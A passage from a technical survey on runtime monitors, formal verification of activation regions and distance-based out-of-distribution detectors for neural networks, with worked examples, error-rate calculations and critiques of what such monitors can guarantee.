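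Cheng and colleagues measured these rates on the same validation images they used to choose γ, so the rates for the chosen setting may be somewhat better than they would be on new images. All the images were handwritten digits like those in training, so the MNIST test contained nothing comparable to the paper's motivating example, a scooter that a network classifies as a car. They also did not compare the monitor with the network's own confidence score, which might have caught many of the same errors without extra computation.

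### Results for stop signs

Cheng and colleagues also trained a network to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They built a monitor for the stop sign alone, using 21 of the 84 neurons in the layer.

| γ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The network's error rate of 3.27% covers all 43 signs, so it cannot be combined with these figures the way the MNIST rate was above. Without the error rate for the images in the stop-sign test, the share of errors caught and the error rate among accepted images are unknown.

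The percentages correspond to whole numbers of images if the test contained 240. In that case, raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the alarms from 79 to 11, but the errors among them only from 8 to 6. This is a much better result than on MNIST, where enlarging the lists made the monitor miss most of the errors it had previously detected. However, the share of alarms that were errors, 6 of 11, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%.

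### Boxes, intervals and tolerance of small changes

An on/off pattern doesn't show how strongly a neuron is activated. Henzinger and colleagues instead record the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the correctly classified training inputs of a class. These limits form a box in activation space, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new activation lies outside the boxes of the predicted class.

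In their two-neuron example, the activations of one class include (0.04, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), and the box runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The box therefore also contains (0.04, 0.39), which never occurred. A single box around a scattered class would contain much of this empty space. Henzinger and colleagues reduce it by clustering each class's activations and drawing a box around each cluster. They can also monitor several layers and accept an input only if its activations fall inside a box at every layer.

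A box needs only two numbers per neuron, whatever the size of the training set. Henzinger and colleagues checked 10,000 MNIST images in 2 seconds with boxes in four layers, and in 17 seconds with a binary decision diagram in one layer. Building the boxes took 8 seconds and building the diagram took 48, but the 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took about 159 seconds more. Octagons, which are boxes with diagonal cuts, fit the data more tightly, but they took 121 seconds in one layer and detected fewer novelties, with more false alarms, than boxes in four layers. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem also chose boxes over more complex shapes in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), partly because complex shapes take more resources to store and check.

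*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes an interval monitor that is intermediate between a pattern and a box. Three thresholds divide each neuron's range into four intervals, which are encoded in two bits, from 00 for the lowest to 11 for the highest. The monitor records combinations of intervals, so it preserves information about how neurons vary together that a box discards. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that Hamming distance loses its physical meaning under this encoding. The neighbouring intervals 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one, even though 01 lies between them.

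Cheng developed this monitor after a problem on a laboratory race track, where a network computed a vehicle's path from camera images. Tiny changes in daylight produced new patterns, which raised alarms in ordinary conditions. For each training image, he therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on the values each neuron could take if every number in the input, or in a chosen earlier layer, changed by up to Δ. If both bounds lie on the same side of the neuron's on/off threshold, he records that state; otherwise, he records both states. As a result, no input within Δ of a training input can raise an alarm.

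On the track this reduced false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%, while detection of darkness, construction sites and ice stayed roughly the same. At ten images a second, 0.125% is still one false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised an alarm. The guarantee applies even when the network's answer is wrong, so if a change smaller than Δ makes the network misclassify a training image, this monitor is certain not to raise an alarm.

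### Evaluations on larger networks

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. *BAM* (2024) applied boxes to object detectors, which locate and label the objects in an image. Other methods of recognising unfamiliar inputs to such detectors require complex loss functions and changes to the network's architecture.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) adapts boxes to networks trained on ImageNet. Image networks often apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so moving an object by a few pixels changes many activations. The method therefore summarises each filter's output by its minimum, its maximum and the share of positions where it is positive. It also replaces the yes-or-no test with a score, the number of monitored quantities that fall outside the limits of the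 best-fitting box. The versions that perform best on ImageNet average this score over all classes, weighted by the probability that the network assigns to each.

For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the averaged count reached an AUROC of 0.951 in an easier test, on images very different from ImageNet, such as close-ups of textures, and 0.786 in a harder test, on images closer to ImageNet's classes. At a threshold that detects 95% of the unfamiliar images, it also flags 22% of familiar ones in the easier test and 66% in the harder one. SCALE, which adjusts the activations and then scores the output, did better on both tests (0.965 and 0.814). On two transformer networks, the same count scored 0.823 and 0.830 in the harder test, higher than all the earlier methods that Yahiaoui and colleagues compared.

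Averaging over classes can also give a training image a positive score, which happens when the network assigns some probability to another class whose boxes exclude the image. The original monitor never flags a training image, because the image always lies inside a box of its own class.

All these ImageNet tests measure whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar images, not whether it recognises wrong answers. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this second ability on a detector that finds road users in laser scans. Instead of keeping a list of patterns, they trained a small network on labelled examples to predict from summary statistics of the detector's activations whether the detector had missed an object in the road ahead. The best version used four consecutive scans and reached an AUROC of 0.704.

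TRIM had to raise an alarm on 76% of the scans without a missed object to catch 95% of the scans with one. Since 15.25% of the test scans had a missed object, the monitor would accept only about a fifth of all scans at this setting, and about 3.6% of those would still have a missed object. Distance to the recorded activations of scans without a miss, with an AUROC of 0.617, gave some information about these errors, but less than TRIM, which was trained on the errors themselves. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

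Researchers have also applied boxes to language models. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) aims to filter out questions beyond a fine-tuned model's competence by adding boxes to the small extra layers that developers train when they fine-tune a model for a particular subject.

### What an alarm proves

Because of how the software builds and searches its lists, an alarm from the 2018 monitor guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within γ of the new one. The network's answer may still be right, as it usually was when the monitor raised an alarm on MNIST at γ = 0. The monitor may even raise an alarm on an image from the training set, because Cheng and colleagues left out the patterns of the training images that the network misclassified (0.66%, or about 400).

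If a monitor raises no warning, that shows only that the input's activation pattern is on the recorded list or close to a pattern that is. At γ = 0, about 37 misclassified digits had patterns identical to those of correctly classified training images. A monitor will inevitably miss some errors where a region contains both correctly and incorrectly classified inputs. An unfamiliar image will also pass every pattern or box monitor at a layer if it produces the same activation there as a familiar image. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that an activation inside a box may belong to an input of a different class, and suggest running a second kind of detector alongside the monitor.

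They also derive a stronger result for boxes that have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. Every correct answer then comes from an activation inside a box, so an alarm proves that the answer is wrong. But a finite dataset cannot confirm convergence, because convergence depends on every possible input of the known classes. Henzinger and colleagues simulated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes, which necessarily removed the false alarms on those images.

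Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor is easier to certify than a statistical detector because an alarm means with certainty that a pattern is not on the list. Test data for a self-driving car will very likely differ from what the car encounters on the road, so a probability estimated from them is hard to defend. Looking up a pattern requires no such estimate, and the result doesn't depend on the weather or the road. An inspector can check the list and the software without knowing the operational profile.

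The argument does establish the guarantee, but a useless monitor can satisfy it too. With γ = 40, every possible pattern of the MNIST layer is on every list, so the monitor never raises an alarm, for a recorded pattern or any other. A monitor that accepted only exact copies of its training images would also satisfy the guarantee. A monitor with γ = 0 or γ = 2 is more useful than either because of how often its alarms coincide with errors. That frequency is a probability, and Cheng and colleagues consider claims about probabilities hard to certify. They choose γ with validation data that they expect to resemble operation, and they note that the 31.66% applies in operation only if the distribution has not shifted.

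A reliability claim also depends mainly on what happens when the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose the system responds to every alarm with a fallback, such as handing the image to a person, and the fallback never fails. The failure probability is then the chance that an input raises no alarm and gets a wrong answer. For MNIST at γ = 0 this is 0.37%, an estimate that comes entirely from labelled images and is valid only for the profile they represent.

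Developers can count the lookup's alarms in operation without labelling anything, which helps them notice when that profile has changed. Cheng and colleagues propose treating frequent new patterns as a sign that the inputs have shifted and the network may need an update. If the MNIST monitor's alarm rate rose from 7.66% to 20%, its developers would have good reason to stop relying on the 0.40% error rate among accepted images. A steady alarm rate would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, since new kinds of input can produce patterns the monitor has already recorded.

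## Proving what a network does throughout an activation region

A monitor can show that an input's activation pattern is on a recorded list, but not how the network treats all the other inputs with that pattern. For some networks, a verifier can determine this. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a claim about the output. It either proves the claim for every input in the set or finds a counterexample, unless it runs out of time first. Researchers usually use a small ball around one input as the set, but they can use an activation region instead.

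### Why balls miss new images

A verifier can prove that a network gives the same answer throughout a ball, which contains every input that differs from a reference input by at most a radius ε in each coordinate. Geng and colleagues point out that these balls hardly ever contain a new image. In the 2021 edition of an annual verification competition, the largest radius for MNIST was 0.05, and even the two most similar images of the same digit were much further apart.

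Larger balls soon include adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that change the network's answer. One training image of a 1 had an adversarial example 0.2 away, while the most similar test image was much further away. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that balls of radius 0.2 covered none of the MNIST test images.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes the distance from a centre to the nearest adversarial example, which gives the radius of the largest ball the verifier can prove there. It then moves the centre to find a larger ball, or joins many balls together. The alternative is to define the set by the network's own activations instead of using balls.

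### Property inference

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for statements of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output has property P". For a pattern σ and a network F, the verifier has to prove that

σ(x) implies P(F(x)), for every input x.

Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

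a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂),

c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b).

The score is c − d for class 1 and d − c for class 2. Suppose a is on and b is off. Then c equals 0.5a, which is positive, and d is zero because −0.5a is negative. Class 1 therefore has the higher score for every input with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. These inputs form an infinite wedge, so no ball can contain them all.

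A pattern that fixes every neuron up to some layer gives a convex region of the input space, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In a large network, such a region may contain only one known input and a few near-copies of it. A pattern at a single later layer combines many of these regions. In the example, "c on, d off" also guarantees class 1, and it holds for both (1, −1), which turns on only a, and (1, 0), which turns on a and b. The pattern "a on, b on" doesn't guarantee either class, because it matches both (1, 0), which belongs to class 1, and (4, 3), which belongs to class 2.

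To find candidate patterns, Gopinath and colleagues train a decision tree that sorts the training inputs by the state of one neuron at a time. If all the inputs at the end of a path have the desired output, the neuron states along that path form a candidate, which the verifier then checks. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the researchers fix the states of more neurons and try again.

The researchers tested this on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with six layers of 50 neurons. One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, all with the advice "clear of conflict". The researchers had to strengthen this pattern before the proof succeeded, in under five minutes. The proof therefore covers a smaller region than the one in which they counted the inputs. In a related proof, the strengthened pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

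Patterns can also speed up other proofs. To show that all inputs in some range lead to "clear of conflict", a verifier can prove that they all match a pattern and, separately, that every input matching the pattern gets this advice. Splitting the proof this way cut the time for one such claim from 31 minutes to 7.

### One pattern for each digit

Geng and colleagues' patterns for the ten MNIST digits span all layers. They call their threshold for including a neuron the relaxation factor δ. By their definition, a share δ of a digit's training images should match the entire pattern, but their mining method, which they describe as approximate, applies δ to each neuron separately. An image fails to match if it deviates at even one neuron, so only 78% of test images match their digit's pattern at δ = 0.99.

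The verifier they used, Marabou, represents a network as a system of equations and inequalities. Each ReLU neuron, v = max(0, u), can be on or off, so the number of combinations to check can double with every neuron. A pattern reduces this number by fixing the state of some neurons. For a neuron that must be on, the researchers replace the equation with v = u and u ≥ 0, and for one that must be off, with v = 0 and u ≤ 0. According to the 2024 paper, the pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 neurons in a network with four layers of 256, leaving 279 undecided. Proving a property throughout a huge activation region can therefore be easier than proving it throughout a small ball of inputs.

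Geng and colleagues checked three properties:

- **No ambiguity.** No input matches the patterns of two digits. This follows at once if one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off. The researchers' proof holds at δ = 0.99 but not at δ = 1, where they could construct an input that matched any given pair of patterns.
- **A constant answer in the region.** Every input that matches the digit's pattern gets that digit as its answer.
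- **A constant answer in part of the region.** The same holds for inputs that match the pattern and also lie in a given ball.

They report a proof of the second property for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99. The network classifies every input that matches the pattern as a 1, anywhere in the input space. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) match the pattern, while balls around the training images cover none of them. The 84% applies only to this digit and may depend on details of the experiment, because the 2024 paper reports 70% for the same digit, network design and δ.

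The test of the third property used seven images from the competition, each with known adversarial examples in the ball around it. With each ball restricted to inputs that match the digit's pattern at δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that the network's answer was constant for all seven at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3. The network still gets the adversarial examples wrong, but they don't match the pattern, so the proof doesn't apply to them. A system that relies on the proof therefore needs a monitor to check whether each input matches the pattern and a fallback for inputs that don't.

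### What the proof leaves open

A verifier compares the network's class scores without using correct labels, so a proof that the network always predicts "1" in a region does not prove that "1" is correct there.

The proof does simplify the reliability estimate. Where the answer is always "1", the region's error rate is exactly the share of its operational inputs whose correct label is something else. An assessor no longer has to ask how the network behaves in the region, only which labels occur there, and labelled test images provide evidence about that. For the patterns of Geng and colleagues, the match counts given earlier lead to these bounds:

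| δ | Matches with the pattern's own digit | Matches with another digit | Share with another label | 95% upper bound on this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 0.31% | 0.43% |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 0% | 0.39% |

The paper gives only the counts. The bounds are a separate, approximate calculation that extends the 3/n rule to cases with exceptions. It replaces the 3 with 4.7 for one exception and 33.8 for 24. If the average number of exceptions were 4.7, there would be a 5% chance of finding one or fewer, and 33.8 is the corresponding average for 24 or fewer.

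The tightest region has no exceptions, but its bound is not the best because so few images match it. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.90 removes one exception but also almost three quarters of the matching images. To support a bound of 0.16%, the patterns at δ = 0.90 would need about 1,850 matches without an exception, which would require a test set more than twice as large. The true share of exceptions may well be lower at 0.90 than at 0.95, but there are too few matches to establish this.

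The table also pools ten regions. At δ = 0.90, only 24 test images match the pattern for the digit 5, and these alone give a bound of about 12%. For the proved region for the digit 1, the paper's table lists 959 matches and no exceptions, which gives a tighter bound of 0.31%. However, the paper's opening figure shows a test image labelled 7 that supposedly matches the verified pattern for 1. Counting it as an exception would raise the bound to about 0.5%.

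The 0.31% could have been calculated without a proof, by running the network on the 959 images and finding no errors. The proof also shows that no untested input can match the pattern and get a different answer. This holds under any operational profile, even if an attacker chooses the inputs. The share of other labels does change with the profile, so the bound applies only if the test images represent future use.

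Geng and colleagues argue that some of the 24 exceptions at δ = 0.99 are labelling errors. If all of them were, the bound would fall from 0.43% to about 0.04%. But their appendix shows only selected images, and a fair correction would also re-examine the 7,815 images counted as correct, since a wrong label can make a wrong answer count as correct. The people relabelling the images should not know the network's answers.

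### Fewer fixed neurons, larger regions

Many of the neurons in these patterns are unnecessary for the proof. In the 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues remove them to obtain what they call minimal specifications. Their most thorough method frees one neuron at a time and reruns the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free; otherwise it returns to its fixed state. Each freed neuron removes a condition, so the region can only grow.

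A faster method frees random groups of neurons. A third begins with adversarial examples and keeps the neurons whose state in at least one example differs from the pattern, since these are the ones that may be keeping the examples out. The results for the digit 1 were:

| Method | Fixed neurons | Runs of the verifier | Test images of a 1 that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
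| One neuron at a time | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| Random groups | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

A pattern is minimal when no more of its neurons can be freed. It may not be the smallest possible pattern, because freeing neurons in a different order can give a different result. The researchers also kept a neuron fixed whenever the verifier took more than five minutes, so the 491 fixed neurons may include some that the proof does not need.

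If the proof covers the whole region, 98.6% is the share of images with a guaranteed answer. But the paper's definition also accepts a proof for only the part of the region inside a ball. The percentages also count only images of the pattern's own digit. In a region where the answer is always "1", the network misclassifies any image of another digit, and a larger region can contain more such images. In the extreme case, the region contains everything the network classifies as "1", and the proof provides no information about reliability.

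### Activation rules in an aircraft taxiing system

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used activation rules without proving them and calculated what the rules contribute to the safety of a whole system. The system, an experimental one from Boeing, steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer, which affects the next camera image.

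The rules for bad estimates, meaning those wrong by more than one metre or five degrees, come from a trained decision tree. One rule, which sets limits on the values of several neurons, matched 755 of 5,554 images, and the network's estimate was bad for all 755. In operation, the system discards an image that matches such a rule and takes another. It stops after ten rejections in a row.

Of 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed the rules. The researchers sorted the network's estimates into five classes of position and three of heading. Keeping only the images that passed raised accuracy from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. The network got the heading right on only about 42% of the rejected images, so the rules picked out images it was more likely to misjudge, but it still got the heading wrong on almost a quarter of the images that passed.

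To estimate how these rates would affect the aircraft's behaviour, Păsăreanu and colleagues counted how often the network produced each estimate for each true state. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network recognised this in 67.5% of all images and in 72.7% of those that passed. The researchers combined these frequencies with simple descriptions of the controller and the aircraft's movement in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps, and the probability that it would turn by more than 35 degrees. The rules lowered both probabilities. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals from the counts, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

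This is one way to get from error rates in activation regions to a claim about a whole system, a step that Zhao considers an open research question. It assumes that the test images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes, which is hard to accept for repeated photographs. In the model, each new image has an 82.1% chance of passing, whatever happened to the last one, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun causes one rejection, a second photograph from the same spot will probably match the same rule and be rejected too. Bad estimates may persist for the same reason, which would make the aircraft more likely to leave the taxiway than the model predicts.

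### How large a network can be

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Chehade and colleagues note, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. As of 2026, the largest published proof for an entire pattern region appears to be for the MNIST network with 1,024 neurons, excluding rules about a network's final scores. For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues verified a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons, but only for inputs that matched a pattern and lay in a ball. At a radius of 0.12, the proof succeeded for three of seven images, and for each it ruled out only one wrong class.

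The 2024 paper describes proofs for VGG-19, an older image network with 8,192 neurons in the layers concerned, as currently impossible. It instead estimates patterns for five classes and tests them with 100 adversarial examples for each of a set of matching images. None of these examples matched the pattern. This is encouraging, but the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer, not to also match the pattern.

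Researchers are still developing general-purpose verifiers, and eight teams entered the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Improvements to these verifiers should also help with verifying activation patterns, since Marabou, one such verifier, needed almost no changes to handle them.

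Transformers add a different difficulty. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that a verifier can solve the problem exactly if the network and the conditions are piecewise linear, as they are with ReLU neurons. Once a pattern fixes all the neurons, only linear equations remain. In a transformer, attention multiplies activations by one another and passes the results through an exponential function, so the equations stay nonlinear even when the neurons are fixed. Many transformers also replace ReLU with smooth functions that have no sharp boundary between on and off. A verifier then has to use upper and lower bounds on each step, and after many layers these can become too loose to prove anything. Theorists do study the problem, and Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), include attention and transformers.

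*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) illustrates the gap. On a small MNIST network, the tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule concerned the final layer, which has one neuron per digit, so little was left to prove. For a rule about the digit 2 in the layer before, the verifier ruled out six of the nine wrong answers in 20 minutes and timed out on the other three.

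They also extracted rules, without trying to prove them, from one layer of CLIP, a transformer-based model that matches images with captions, using 263,168 activations per image. Of the test images that matched the rule for correct answers, CLIP classified 67% correctly. The published percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly and 49 incorrectly classified images, which is also 67% correct, so images that matched the rule were no more likely to be classified correctly than test images in general. With several hundred images and a quarter of a million activations per image, a decision tree can easily find patterns that fit the training images by chance.

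For networks too large to verify, Gopinath and colleagues (2019) suggest estimating the share of a region's inputs that have the desired output and accepting the region if that share exceeds a threshold. They tried this on a larger MNIST network, using patterns at an intermediate layer to give an answer without running the remaining layers. With a threshold of 98%, computing time fell by 22% and accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, or four more errors per thousand images.

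## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance in activation space

Proofs about whole activation regions have so far succeeded only for small networks, but measuring the distance between activations works for networks of any size because it takes one run of the network and some arithmetic. An out-of-distribution detector is a monitor that flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Distance-based detectors score each input by how far its activation is from those of the training inputs, and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold. The known region is then the set of all activations with scores at or below the threshold, including many that no training input has produced.

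### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how far activations normally vary in each direction. They run the N training inputs through the network, record the activation h(x) at the layer before the class scores, and compute the mean activation μ_c of each class c. They then compute a single covariance matrix S for all classes:

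S = (1/N) Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − μ_c(i)) (h(xᵢ) − μ_c(i))ᵀ,

where c(i) is the class of training input i. The diagonal entries of S measure how much each neuron varies around its class mean, and the other entries measure whether two neurons rise and fall together. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the closest class mean:

D(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to deviations in directions where activations vary a lot. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs are not flagged, which requires no unfamiliar examples. The known region consists of one ellipsoid around each class mean, all with the same size, shape and orientation because the classes share S.

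Lee and colleagues justify the shared matrix with a result from statistics. If the activations of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have the same form as those from a standard classifier's final layer. Other distributions can also lead to that form, so the activations need not be Gaussian, and in practice they often aren't.

### A two-neuron example

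Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training activations of one class are (2, 2), (8, 8), (4, 6) and (6, 4). Their mean is (5, 5). Each neuron has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, because the two neurons mostly rise and fall together. For an activation that deviates from the mean by (u, v), the formula becomes

D = (5u² − 8uv + 5v²) / 9.

One new activation, (9, 9), continues the pattern of the training data beyond its largest value. Another, (7, 3), has one neuron high and the other low.

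| | (9, 9) | (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the mean | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance D | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| Inside the box from 2 to 8 on each neuron | no | yes |

If the class's activations were Gaussian with this mean and covariance, 95% of them would have a D below about 6. With that threshold, the detector accepts (9, 9) and raises an alarm for (7, 3). No threshold on Euclidean distance could produce this result, since (7, 3) is closer to the mean. A box monitor accepts (7, 3) and raises an alarm for (9, 9). Cheng and colleagues use a similar picture in their 2023 tutorial to explain why checking each neuron separately is not enough.

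### Distance to the k-th nearest stored activation

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the activations of each class for normality and found them non-Gaussian. Their detector makes no assumption about the shape of the known region. It divides every training activation by its length and stores the result. It then scales a new input's activation the same way, computes its Euclidean distance to each stored activation, and takes the k-th smallest distance, r_k, as the score. The threshold λ is again usually the value that 95% of familiar inputs score below.

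An activation therefore belongs to the known region if at least k stored activations lie within λ of it. With k = 1, a single odd training image makes its surroundings count as familiar. A larger k prevents this, and Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This method allows the region a flexible shape, but the detector has to store and search all the training activations. Modern software can search them in milliseconds.

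Dividing activation vectors by their length can reverse which of two inputs looks more familiar. In the two-neuron example with k = 2, the undivided distances are 5.8 for (9, 9) and 4.2 for (7, 3), so (7, 3) looks more familiar. After division, (9, 9), (8, 8) and (2, 2) become the same point. The distance for (9, 9) falls to zero and the distance for (7, 3) is 0.38, so (9, 9) now looks more familiar.

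In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) also divide each activation by its length before computing Mahalanobis distance. They found that in many networks the lengths of activations varied far more than a Gaussian model allows, and that short activations got small distances whether or not the input was familiar. Plain black or single-coloured images often produce short activations, so the original detector could accept them as familiar. On three networks, it failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, but failed none once the activations were divided by their lengths.

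### Measuring a detector

The AUROC figures in earlier sections follow from a simple formula. If s_u is the score of a random unfamiliar input and s_f that of a random familiar one, then, with ties counting half,

AUROC = P(s_u > s_f) + ½ P(s_u = s_f).

If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 5 and two unfamiliar ones score 4 and 6, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common unfamiliar inputs are when the system is in use. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it isn't enough to calculate how often a system will fail.

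An assessor needs two rates at a chosen threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that don't. Papers on this subject usually treat "familiar" as the positive result and so call the miss rate the "false-positive rate". The table gives miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Sun and colleagues and the ImageNet figures from Müller and Hein.

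| Familiar images and network | Detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | Mahalanobis | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one network | k-th nearest activation | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, average of 44 networks | Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ImageNet, average of 44 networks | k-th nearest activation | 48.9% |
| ImageNet, average of 44 networks | Mahalanobis, divided by length | 34.9% |
| ImageNet, best of 44 networks | Mahalanobis, divided by length | 17.7% |

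Neither detector is always better. Even on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance missed fewer photographs of house numbers than the nearest-activation detector (9% against 28%) but more photographs of places (84% against 48%). The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of detector. Using the highest class probability as a measure of familiarity gave a miss rate of 27.0% on the best ImageNet network, compared with an average of 52.7% across all 44 networks.

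Most of the sets of unfamiliar images contain some pictures of ImageNet classes, so some of the misses are not really detection errors. The lowest miss rate on NINCO, whose creators removed such pictures, was still 18.4%, so these pictures do not explain most of the remaining misses.

Suppose 1% of the inputs a deployed network receives are unfamiliar and a detector achieves the 17.7% miss rate. Of 10,000 inputs, it flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones and 82 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, so about one in seven flagged inputs is unfamiliar. Among the inputs it accepts, the share of unfamiliar ones falls from 1% to about 0.19%. This reduction is useful, provided that the unfamiliar inputs in deployment are as easy to detect as those in the benchmark.

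Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) point out in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* that detectors which do well on everyday photographs often do much worse on medical and industrial images. One reason is that the most informative layer varies between datasets. Lee and colleagues combined scores from several layers, using weights fitted to validation examples, and slightly adjusted each image before scoring it. Together, these steps cut the share of house-number images missed from 45.5% to 3.6% for a network trained on CIFAR-10. But when Krumpl and colleagues fitted such weights to different sets of unfamiliar images, early layers received the most weight for one medical dataset, middle layers for another and late layers for ImageNet.

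Their own detector, PRISM, needs no unfamiliar examples. It joins the activations of several layers into one list and finds the directions in which familiar inputs vary most. It then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the activation outside them. With one configuration for all domains, PRISM had the highest average AUROC of the detectors they compared. But because the two quantities are multiplied, an activation with no part outside the main directions scores zero and counts as familiar, however far it is from every class mean.

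### Unfamiliar, out of bounds or wrong

A safety engineer may want to answer three separate questions about an input: whether it is unlike the training data, whether it falls outside the conditions in which the developers intend the system to work, and whether the network will get it wrong. The first two are easy to confuse because, as Cheng and colleagues note, developers often specify the intended conditions incompletely and let the collected data define the rest. The combinations below assume an image classifier intended for use in daylight of any brightness.

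| Unlike the training data | Outside intended use | Wrong answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | a training image that the network still misclassifies |
| yes | no | no | a brightened photograph of a cat, classified as a cat |
| yes | no | yes | a brightened photograph of a truck, classified as a plane |
| yes | yes | yes | a frog, shown to a classifier of cats and dogs |
| no | yes | no | a night photograph like some in the training set, classified correctly |

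The night photograph is a hypothetical case, and checking the time would detect it more reliably than any measurement of activations. The other examples come from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as familiar as an input can be. Its accuracy on test images fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness, to 55.2% when they tripled it, and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. The decline is gradual, so it doesn't show at what brightness the images become out-of-distribution. A detector that flagged every image at double brightness would reject four correct answers for each error it caught.

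Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of each test image, to find out how much even a perfect one would help. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on each pair, for 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial examples.

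In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share in the scenarios with altered images and adversarial examples, where it also rejected many correct answers. The six real monitors also ranked differently by errors caught than by unfamiliar images detected. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not detect the largest share of unfamiliar images.

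In deployment, the share of errors caught could be far lower than 93%, because it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Take a network that gets 5% of familiar inputs wrong and every input from a new class wrong. A perfect detector of new-class inputs catches 95% of the errors if half of all inputs belong to new classes, but only 17% if 1% do, because most errors then occur on familiar inputs.

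### The case against distance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection. These detectors measure whether an activation is unusual, but users want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, so its activations may lack the information needed to detect a new class.

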